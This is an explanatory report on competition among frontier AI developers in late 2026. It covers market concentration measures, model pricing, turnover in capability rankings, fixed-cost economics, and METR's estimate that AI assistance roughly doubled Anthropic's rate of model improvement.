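# Competition among frontier AI developers: market structure, release speed and safety

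## What a frontier AI developer is and what it sells

A frontier AI developer is an organisation whose best general-purpose AI model is the most capable available or close to it. At the start of December 2026, three companies clearly qualify: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta, SpaceX's xAI and several Chinese laboratories are some way behind. All of them compete for customers, chips and researchers, and each tries to reach new capabilities before the others. Economists and competition authorities study this rivalry because much of the economy may come to depend on a few suppliers. AI safety researchers study it because a company that fears a rival's next release has a reason to shorten its testing.

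### From training to sale

These companies make foundation models. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that users can adapt to many tasks. It consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works*.

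Training sets those numbers. In the long first stage, pretraining, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text split into tokens, which are usually parts of words. The model predicts each next token, and the program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right prediction more likely. A pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions poorly, so developers train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its output, and programming or mathematics problems whose solutions a computer can check. This later training produced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, dates the first of them to September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its o1 series.

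Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. A developer pays to train each model once, before any customer uses it, and then pays for inference every time someone does. If making the model costs F and processing a million tokens costs c, the developer has spent F + cn by the time it has processed n million tokens. The model's design affects both F and c. Kimi K3, for instance, uses only an estimated 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, which keeps c far lower than the model's size would suggest.

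Reliable figures for F are scarce. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) relayed a CNBC report that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, cost $4.6 million to train, but the number came from an unnamed source and CNBC could not verify it. Such figures also tend to leave out salaries and failed experiments. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute (computing power) and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but that total covers much more than the training of one model.

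Prices for use are easier to find because developers publish them. Most developers sell access through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model, and charge by the token. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, its best model, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks models.

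The price per token is a poor guide to the price of a piece of work, because models differ in how many tokens they use for it. Willison (2026) had Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen draw a pelican on a bicycle at two reasoning levels. The drawing took 5,311 output tokens and cost 3.99 cents at the lower level, and took 31,477 tokens and cost 23.61 cents at the higher one. The token price was the same both times, about $7.50 per million. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* describes the same effect across the whole market. Its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, but a customer's total bill can still rise because AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, use so many more tokens.

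Developers also sell subscriptions, usually at a fixed monthly fee, to chat assistants and programming tools. Others build the model into a product that people already use, as Tencent did when it put its Hunyuan model into the messaging app WeChat. Cloud companies also resell models. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) reported that, in the week to 6 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both offered managed agents through Amazon's Bedrock service, OpenAI's as a public preview and Anthropic's as a beta version billed by Amazon. Developers restrict some sales. According to Parekh's *‘New and Improved’ in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google. ARD #154* (2026), Anthropic sells one model under two names: Claude Fable, with full safeguards, for everyone, and Claude Mythos, with looser restraints, for vetted cybersecurity and life-science organisations.

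An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer gives up control over who uses the model but can still earn income from it. Moonshot sold Kimi K3 through its API first and promised to release the weights later that month. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a price of $15 per million output tokens, up from $4 for the company's previous model. A licence can also set conditions on commercial use. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba's licence for that model requires a separate agreement from model-hosting services and coding assistants that earn more than $50 million a year from it. Large models can also be hard to run. One version of Kimi K2 Thinking was a 658-gigabyte download and needed two top-end Mac desktops to produce about 15 tokens a second.

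### The layers of supply

A model developer depends on suppliers below it and often on sellers above it. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, divide the chain into five layers:

- **Chips.** Nvidia designs the processors on which many developers train and run their models.
- **Cloud and data centres.** Amazon houses such chips in data centres and rents out their use.
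- **Data.** Reddit has licensed its users' posts to developers as training text.
- **Models.** Anthropic trains the Claude models.
- **Applications.** GitHub, which Microsoft owns, sells the programming assistant Copilot.

Google works at nearly all of these layers. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and runs a cloud business. It collects data through its search engine and YouTube, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its own products. Economists call it vertical integration when one company owns several stages of supply. Frost and colleagues find that Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also work at most or all layers, as do Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in China.

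OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, make some of the best models but in early 2026 had little business of their own in selling chips or cloud services. They were adding capacity through partnerships and investment deals. As a result, they often buy from and sell through their competitors. Amazon offers both companies' agents on Bedrock and also makes its own model family, Nova.

### What counts as the frontier

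"The frontier" usually means the most capable models. Artificial Analysis (2026) measures capability with an index of nine tests, with a quarter of the weight each on office work, programming, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Since October 2026, 60% of the index has come from tests with private questions or answers, which makes it harder for developers to train for the tests.

In late November, Artificial Analysis's *LLM Leaderboard* scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 61. The top five models all came from these three companies. Meta's best model scored 50.

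Differences of a few points should not carry much weight, because they may depend on the choice of test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used 206 tasks from fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design, finance and law. The choice of test is less likely to explain the 11-point gap between Google and Meta.

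The list also depends on the date. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Among models released up to mid-August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, Moonshot's Kimi K3 157.3 and Google's best model 157.1. The gap between the last two was well within the margin of error, and on that evidence Google belonged with the followers. At the end of September, Google gave selected users Gemini 4 Argon, its first large proprietary model in over seven months, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) counted Google among the top three again. A month later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked another Google model first, although most customers could not yet use it. Public rankings sometimes include models that few people can buy, and they leave out models that companies keep for internal use.

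A buyer may care more about capability for the price. The OECD defines an "AI Economic Frontier" made up of the models that offer the highest available performance at a given price, so a small, cheap model can qualify alongside the strongest one. In April 2026, eight developers had a model on it. Artificial Analysis draws a similar line using the cost of a whole task instead of the price per token. On 17 November 2026, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models on that line. Google had none, although it scored higher than Meta. Claude Fable 5.2, the most capable model, cost $26.54 per task at its highest setting, while GPT-6.2 Astra cost $4.00 and scored three points lower.

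Ranking companies by computing resources gives yet another list, which depends on whether one counts ownership or use. The largest owners of data centres, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had no model among the five most capable in November, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is a hyperscaler. Counting use adds Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent the computing power they do not own. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power the leading developers rent or use, in H100-equivalents (one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). This measure has some value for forecasting who might lead next year, because compute limits how many experiments a company can run, but it is a poor guide to who leads today.

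### The main developers in December 2026

The numbers in brackets are scores on the Artificial Analysis index in late November 2026.

| Developer | Owner | Best public model | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Independent | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | No |
| OpenAI (US) | Independent | GPT-6.2 Astra (62) | No |
| Google DeepMind (UK/US) | Alphabet, Google's parent | Gemini 4 Neon (61) | No |
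| Meta (US) | Meta Platforms | Muse Wonder; its Full version scores 50 | No |
| xAI (US) | SpaceX | Grok 4.7 | No |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Independent | Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) | Not by late October; those of Kimi K3 are |
| Alibaba (China) | Alibaba Group | Qwen4 Max (43) | Earlier Qwen3.8-Max: yes, with commercial limits |
| DeepSeek (China) | High-Flyer, a hedge fund | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | Independent | GLM-5.3 | Yes |

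The models at the top of the table are recent. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) notes that Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. FORSMILE's list for the first week of December includes a new Google voice model, Gemini 4 Live, but no new flagship from any of the three leaders.

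xAI is hard to place. In Epoch AI's data its Grok 4.6 stood about six points below the leader in August, level with Alibaba's best model of the time. Yet in October Grok 4.7 scored higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis' main test of office work, 1638 against 1609, on the same day that Carbon took first place overall.

The best models with downloadable weights come from China, and how far they trail the best closed models depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis moved to its new index in October, the gap between the best closed model and the best model it classed as open-weight went from 3 points to 12. Because the new index uses different tests, the increase does not show that Chinese laboratories suddenly fell behind. It may mean that the older, more public tests overstated how good their models were. In cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI, the strongest open-weight model,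 GLM-5.3, performed in October 2026 about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

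## How many frontier developers there are

Recent counts of AI developers range from two to 85. Some include anyone who offers a language model, while others include only the companies with the strongest models, the highest sales or the best access to capital. The broad counts help to explain why prices fall, but whether competition reduces safety testing depends more on how many companies are close enough to overtake the leader.

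### Counting companies

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) give the highest count in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software can send requests to hundreds of models. By early December 2025, models from 85 organisations had appeared there, up from 43 at the start of the year. The total includes organisations that only modify someone else's open-weight model. The number of organisations making closed models had stayed at ten since April.

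In January 2024, the OECD counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding. By April 2026 it counted 47, and the number of available models had risen from 22 to 453. The number of developers on its economic frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years.

The OECD draws that frontier by giving each text model on sale in a given month a quality score, a weighted average of common benchmarks. It then compares the models' prices per token and keeps the cheapest model at each level of quality. Suppose model A scores 60 and costs $10 per million tokens, model B scores 50 and costs $2, and model C scores 45 and costs $3. A and B are on the frontier, but C isn't because B is both better and cheaper.

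The rise from 2 to 8 therefore means that more companies offer a model that no rival beats on both quality and price, not that eight companies can build the best model. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few large sellers dominate it, but finds that models stay on the frontier for only a few months.

### Measuring concentration

A simple count gives Anthropic and a ten-person start-up the same weight. To account for size, economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage market share and add up the results. Two equal firms score 50² + 50² = 5,000, ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, so an HHI of 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms.

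US antitrust agencies use the index to decide which mergers need a closer look. Their 2023 guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, down from a threshold of 2,500 in the 2010 guidelines.

Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the HHI for paid use of language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 3,215 in early 2024 and 2,086 in early 2026. The market was as concentrated as one with 2.2 equal-sized firms in early 2023 and 4.8 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% over the period, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek's share rose from zero to 13% within 18 months.

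The direction of this change is plausible, but the exact figures call for caution because Du had no data on how much each company sold and used proxies for market shares. The paper draws on OpenRouter's list prices for 318 models, Epoch AI's records of models and their training, and 62 price observations that Du compiled by hand.

Du also calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated", which is correct only under the 2010 guidelines. Concentration has fallen, but under the current (2023) guidelines the market is still highly concentrated at 2,086, as it was at every earlier point in the series. This weakens Du's suggestion that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action has become less urgent.

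Akimitsu (2026), a study of the whole AI supply chain in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports a very different figure for 2025, an HHI of about 490, which is equivalent to some twenty firms of equal size. It calculates a developer's share as its share of the frontier models released that year, according to Epoch AI. A model that nobody uses therefore counts as much as the one behind ChatGPT, and a company can raise its share by releasing many versions. The definition of a frontier model is also broad, since the sample has 164 models for 2025 alone. The index is useful as a sign of how many organisations can build advanced models, but it is of little use to an antitrust authority assessing market power.

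The same releases look far more concentrated by country. Akimitsu's index for countries rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, because almost all of these models come from the United States and China. The 2026 value is provisional because it is based on only 23 models.

### Tokens, money and users

Shares of use are better evidence than shares of releases, but use can be measured in tokens, money or people, and the first two can give very different results. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models processed 78% of the tokens on the platform in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31% a year earlier, while closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the money. These shares imply that a token from a closed model cost about ten times as much on average as one from an open-weight model.

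By tokens, OpenRouter's market is fairly fragmented. Akimitsu calculated an HHI of 1,149 for 20 July 2026, when the largest developer had 19%.

However, a single routing platform is a poor sample of the market. OpenRouter warns that its rankings leave out traffic that customers send straight to a developer's own API. Its customers are mostly app developers, and Demirer and colleagues describe them as disproportionately young and start-up-oriented. OpenRouter is also small. It processed a little over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry processed in the second quarter alone. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using OpenRouter in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of open models, partly because its figures lean towards models that have no API elsewhere. A company that uses only Claude has little need of a router, so the platform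 probably understates the largest developers' share.

The market looks much more concentrated in surveys of businesses. According to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), Anthropic received 55% of business spending on language-model APIs, up from 40% a year earlier. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Open models accounted for 19% of usage and 4% of spending. According to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026), the survey covered nearly 400 US decision-makers in September 2026.

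Adding the squares of the three companies' shares gives an HHI of about 2,770 for 2025 and 4,070 for 2026. By this measure, the market for business APIs became much more concentrated and is now nearly as concentrated as Du's market was in early 2023, though Anthropic now leads instead of OpenAI.

Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, which is a reason to look for other evidence. An earlier survey by another investment firm, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, estimated OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56%. a16z has invested in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* points out, and it polled only 100 executives. Each firm's survey put a company it had invested in ahead. The surveys also differ in date and in the size of the companies covered, so bias may not fully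 explain the different results.

Payment records avoid some of these problems. Ramp, which businesses use to pay their bills, can see which of them pay for AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a business as a user in any month it pays for an AI product. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reported that Anthropic led OpenAI by 41% to 39% in May 2026 and that OpenAI was catching up by August. The index counts a firm that pays $20 the same as one that pays $1 million, so a narrow lead in customers can go with a wide lead in spending.

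Anthropic also leads in total revenue. It earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI earned $10 billion, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). OpenAI has concentrated more on consumers, so Anthropic's lead among businesses is probably larger than its lead in total revenue.

Google's 9% is probably too low. Pejic notes that Google sells much of its business AI as part of Google Workspace and Google Cloud, and that this income does not show up as API spending. Google did better in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), which reports the platforms companies mainly used to build AI agents. Of 162 companies in August, 33% named OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's. The same three companies lead each sample, though their order changes.

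OpenAI still leads among consumers. The analytics company Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share of AI assistant users at 46.4% at the end of May 2026, the first time it had fallen below half, according to The Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026). Digital Applied (2026) gives Gemini's share in the same data as 27.7% and Claude's as 10.3%. ChatGPT's share had dropped by almost 19 percentage points since December 2024, but its monthly users had grown to 1.1 billion because the whole market was expanding.

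The table compares these measures. The bottom two rows apply the formula to just the published shares of the three largest companies. Including the small remaining share would raise the index only slightly.

| Shares measured by | Date | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released (Akimitsu) | 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter (Akimitsu) | July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
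| Proxies for paid use (Du) | Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| Users of AI assistants (Sensor Tower) | May 2026 | about 3,030 | 3.3 |
| Business spending on APIs (Menlo Ventures) | September 2026 | about 4,070 | 2.5 |

Many organisations can build and release a model, but few earn much from one. A high Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which indicates a concentrated market, can result from better products as well as from weak competition. Quality probably explains much of the concentration in this market, since the companies with the strongest models also earn most of the money.

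### Entry and exit since 2022

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it had a long lead. Google and Anthropic were its main early challengers, and Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. The largest group of later entrants came from China. In May 2024 DeepSeek offered its V2 model at $0.14 per million input tokens, while OpenAI's new GPT-4o cost $5. Early in 2025 DeepSeek offered a reasoning model, R1, at $0.55, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du dates the start of serious price competition to the launch of V2.

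By 2025 Chinese organisations were releasing more of the models in Epoch AI's frontier sample than American organisations were, 79 against 68. Downloads of open models changed similarly. Longpre and colleagues found that before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from China had 17.1% of downloads and those from the United States had 15.8%. Much of the rest went to models from individual users and international online groups.

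The Chinese entrants have won far more usage than revenue, at least in the United States. 岳 reports that they account for 89% of American companies' spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi models for 61%. But open models account for only 4% of all model spending, so Kimi gets about 2.4% of the total.

Some early rivals of OpenAI gave up trying to build leading general-purpose models of their own, though they neither closed nor were bought. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's three founders and most of its staff, and paid to license its models. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June, and Google made one with Character.AI in August. Such deals reduce the number of serious competitors, but a list of active companies does not show the reduction.

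xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026. The merger did not reduce the number of developers, because SpaceX had no large language model of its own. It did mean that one more developer now belonged to a large parent company, which left Anthropic and OpenAI as the only independent American developers near the frontier.

### How often the leader changes

The top companies have often changed rank. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year. Google then rose to just above 40% after it released Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. In late August, xAI took a large share from both with Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model.

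Individual models gained and lost share even faster. None of the ten most-used models of December 2025 existed in February of that year. They handled about 30% of tokens in September and about 60% in December.

The leading developers on OpenRouter changed again in 2026. In the first week of December 2025, the platform's most-used model was xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, with 652 billion of 5.4 trillion tokens. By 20 July 2026, about 66% of tokens went to Chinese developers' models. These swings are probably larger than in the wider market, because OpenRouter's customers can switch models very easily.

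Developers also hold the lead in capability for less time than they used to. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each held the top score on Artificial Analysis's index for about a year. From about April 2024, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI overtook one another more often and by smaller margins. Tunguz's *Model release exhaustion* found that, since November 2025, the median time between gains of three points or more in the best score has been about 3.5 months. A company that can lose first place within months risks more by delaying a release than one with a year's lead.

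The leading model can change while the leading company stays the same. Among programmers on OpenRouter, Claude 3.7 and then Claude 4 replaced Claude 3.5, and Anthropic kept the lead until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1. Demirer and colleagues also found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet family mostly took usage from earlier Sonnet models. Figures on the lifespan of top models therefore make their developers look less secure than they are.

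### A two-horse race or an open market?

Two recent publications reach nearly opposite conclusions from this record. Pejic, a writer on technology and finance, argues that only Anthropic and Google still have a realistic chance of leading. Pejic's main reason is that frontier models require enormous long-term spending, so the developers with the best access to money will build the best models. Google can draw on its other businesses, and Anthropic raised $107 billion through its stock market listing and a private placement.

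Pejic thinks OpenAI cannot easily follow Anthropic in going public. Anthropic listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion instead of the expected $2 trillion, and investors would probably be less generous to OpenAI, which has lower revenue and an operating loss 24 times as large. A low valuation would bring OpenAI less cash and damage its reputation as a leader.

This is a reasonable warning about OpenAI's finances, but it does not describe the market in December 2026. OpenAI had the second-highest score on Artificial Analysis's index in late November, and its model cost less than a sixth as much per task as Claude Fable 5.2. Its share of business API spending had risen over the year, and it had the most popular consumer assistant. Pejic also overstates the link between money and quality. Google was already very rich in August 2026, when its best model scored about the same as one from Moonshot.

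*Generative AI* (2026), a study that the consultancy RBB Economics wrote for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, finds that prices are falling sharply, market leaders keep losing their place, and start-ups win most new revenue from applications. It concludes that the evidence is consistent with effective competition and that authorities should keep monitoring the market instead of introducing broad rules in advance.

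CCIA is a trade association whose members have included Amazon, Google and Meta, all of which would benefit from that advice. It has published similar conclusions before. RBB Economics found dynamic competition in the Asia-Pacific region in CCIA's *New Economic Report Finds Dynamic Competition Across the GenAI Stack in APAC* (2026), and Copenhagen Economics had found a dynamic European market in a study for CCIA Europe. The European submission conceded, however, that partnerships between large cloud providers and AI start-ups could harm competition.

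The facts in the November study nevertheless agree with independent work. The OECD also finds steep price falls, and Demirer and colleagues also find rapid turnover. It is less clear how much these facts prove, because much of the price competition takes place among open models, which many companies can host and sell. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models usually kept their launch price while they were on sale, and that their successors often launched at about the same price. Customers got more for their money, but the leading developers competed mostly through better models.

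The point about start-ups depends on whether Anthropic and OpenAI count as start-ups. Menlo Ventures reports that "AI-native" companies receive 96% of the $34 billion that businesses spend on AI coding tools. These young companies are winning the market, but Anthropic and OpenAI are the largest of them, and $24 billion of the spending goes to AI laboratories' own coding agents.

Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, are more pessimistic than RBB Economics. They focus less on recent prices than on the inputs a new developer needs, and they regard computing power as the most serious bottleneck. The OECD considers both kinds of evidence. It sees real competition among models today but expects the risks from concentrated inputs to grow.

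That mixed judgement fits the record best. Economists call a market contestable if rivals can enter it and win customers, even if a few firms dominate it now. The market for cheap, capable models is contestable in this sense, since DeepSeek and Moonshot entered it and took a large share of usage within a few years. The top of the market has proved much harder to enter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have repeatedly overtaken one another, but all three already existed when ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

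## Why high fixed costs favour a few developers, and what works against it

A frontier model is expensive to develop, but serving one more customer costs comparatively little. Economists expect industries with this cost structure to have few firms, because a large seller can spread development costs over more sales. In AI, however, followers can often match an older leading model for a fraction of what it originally cost, and some of them give their models away.

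### From large costs to few firms

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) bases the argument on the gap between the large one-off cost of pretraining and the low cost of inference. It cites an estimate that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. Adapting a model to a particular use, such as answering patients' questions, adds a smaller fixed cost.

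If a model costs F to develop and c per million tokens to run, the average cost per million tokens is F/n + c, where n is the number of tokens sold, in millions. If F is $1 billion and c is $2, a developer that sells 100 trillion tokens has an average cost of $12 per million, while one that sells ten times as many has an average cost of $3. The larger developer could charge $5 per million and make a profit of $2. At that price, the smaller one would cover its running costs but not recover all of its development cost. Economists call this advantage of size an economy of scale.

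Foundation models also have economies of scope, meaning one company can make several products together more cheaply than separate companies could. The same model can edit text, plan a holiday and check code. A company that trained a model only for lawyers would have to recover the whole cost of pretraining from lawyers.

Korinek and Vipra worry that these advantages could make the market tip, leaving one firm with most of it. Many digital platform markets tipped in the early 2000s. A first mover attracted many entrants, all of them lost money for years, and then most gave up and the survivors earned monopoly profits. Besides economies of scale and scope, the platforms benefited from user data, customers' reluctance to switch, and network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join. Language models have much weaker network effects, since a ChatGPT user gains little when a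 stranger signs up, and this weakens the comparison with platforms.

The cost of reaching the frontier has grown much faster in AI. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems roughly tripled each year over 15 years. They think this helps explain why Inflection AI, Adept and Character.AI gave up competing on their own in 2024. But the market was growing too, and they left open whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

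### How many firms can cover the cost

In a simple model, customers spend S a year in total and N identical firms share the sales equally, so each sells S/N. In a standard version, each firm keeps a fraction 1/N of its sales after paying to serve its customers. With two firms, each keeps half of its sales, and with five, each keeps a fifth, because more rivals mean lower prices. Each firm therefore earns S/N² before its fixed cost F. New firms enter as long as they can cover F, so entry stops near N = √(S/F).

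With S = $100 billion and F = $4 billion, the market has room for five firms. Each earns $100 billion / 25 = $4 billion, just enough to cover its fixed cost. A sixth firm would cut everyone's earnings to $2.8 billion. If F is $25 billion, the market has room for only two.

The number of firms grows more slowly than sales, because each new rival also reduces the others' margins. If S quadruples to $400 billion and F stays at $4 billion, the number of firms only doubles, from five to ten.

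The economist John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), explained why even that increase may not happen. In some industries firms choose F, rather than facing a set amount like the price of a factory, because spending more on research or advertising wins customers. A larger market makes a better product more valuable to its seller, so firms spend more as the market grows. If S quadruples to $400 billion and the leading firms raise F from $4 billion to $16 billion in response, there is still room for only five. Frontier AI fits this description well, since developers spend more on each generation of models mainly to make it better than their rivals'.

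The number of firms also depends on how hard they compete on price. If all models were identical and developers undercut one another until the price fell to marginal cost c, none could recover the fixed cost F, and in the long run only one could survive. Korinek and Vipra thought the market in late 2024 was close to this, with prices that barely covered the cost of inference. Developers can avoid this outcome by selling models that differ in speed, style or the formats they handle.

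So far, sales seem to have grown at least as fast as costs. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of eightfold a year in the first months of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. That spending includes inference as well as development, so it is only a rough guide to F. Still, these figures do not suggest that room for competitors has been shrinking.

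### A lead that feeds itself

Korinek and Vipra also describe an advantage that older digital markets lacked. AI developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, so a developer with a better model can build its next one faster, and then use that model to speed up work on the one after. The lead keeps growing as long as further progress does not become harder too quickly.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has produced the most detailed evidence on whether this is happening. Over eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on model performance, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as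 it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

That estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

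METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

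These findings call for caution because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, while research also involves choosing which problems to work on. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The company said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, unpublished know-how is a barrier to entry.

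Faster programming also speeds up overall progress much less than it speeds up engineering. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 essay, estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. This is because engineering is only part of the work, researchers also need compute for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs instead of better methods. METR's estimate is considerably higher, so the measurement is still unsettled.

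Even a real doubling of speed widens a developer's lead only if its rivals do not speed up as much. Suppose a developer leads its rival by six months of progress at their original pace. If it alone doubles its pace, after a year it will lead by 18 months of progress at the original pace. If both double their pace, the gap in capability stays the same, and the rival can reach the leader's present position in three months instead of six.

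The evidence from 2026 looks more like developers speeding up together. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling about every month. The 2026 essay suggests that most people at Google DeepMind may be using Anthropic's models. If so, Anthropic is selling a rival some of the benefit of its lead. Google also returned to the top three that autumn after falling behind.

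That could change if developers kept their strongest models to themselves. The OECD lists self-improving models and selective access to the best models among the risks to competition.

### What helps followers catch up

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell nearly 80% in 27 months, so prices roughly halved each year. They fell in every market segment, including coding and agents. At that rate, a developer charging $10 for a given quality today can expect the going price to be about $5 in a year.

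Falling prices favour developers with enough money to pay for several generations of models in a row. A developer has to recover the cost of a model before rivals match it for less, so the faster prices fall, the more it depends on having its next model ready.

Better training methods help new entrants more directly, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. The figure covers later training as well as pretraining, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov commented there that the largest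 models, such as Claude Fable, could have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Anthropic earns more than that in a day, so the final training run is only a small part of F. Most of the fixed cost probably lies in researchers' pay and the many experiments used to decide which run is worth doing, though Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A follower that learns the right method can skip many of those experiments.

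Open-weight models show how quickly followers can catch up with a leader. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a closed developer pulled ahead with an advance that open developers then worked out how to copy. The researchers tested models from each era on benchmarks typical of the time and found that open models caught up in half the time it had taken in the previous era.

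Three eras are too few to establish a trend. Cloutier and colleagues also measured how long open developers took to match the first closed model of an era, and by then closed developers had improved on that model. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months in cybersecurity is a more useful measure of the distance to the current frontier, though it covers only one field. The lag may be longer in work that public benchmarks cover badly, since the measured gap widened when Artificial Analysis moved to more private tests.

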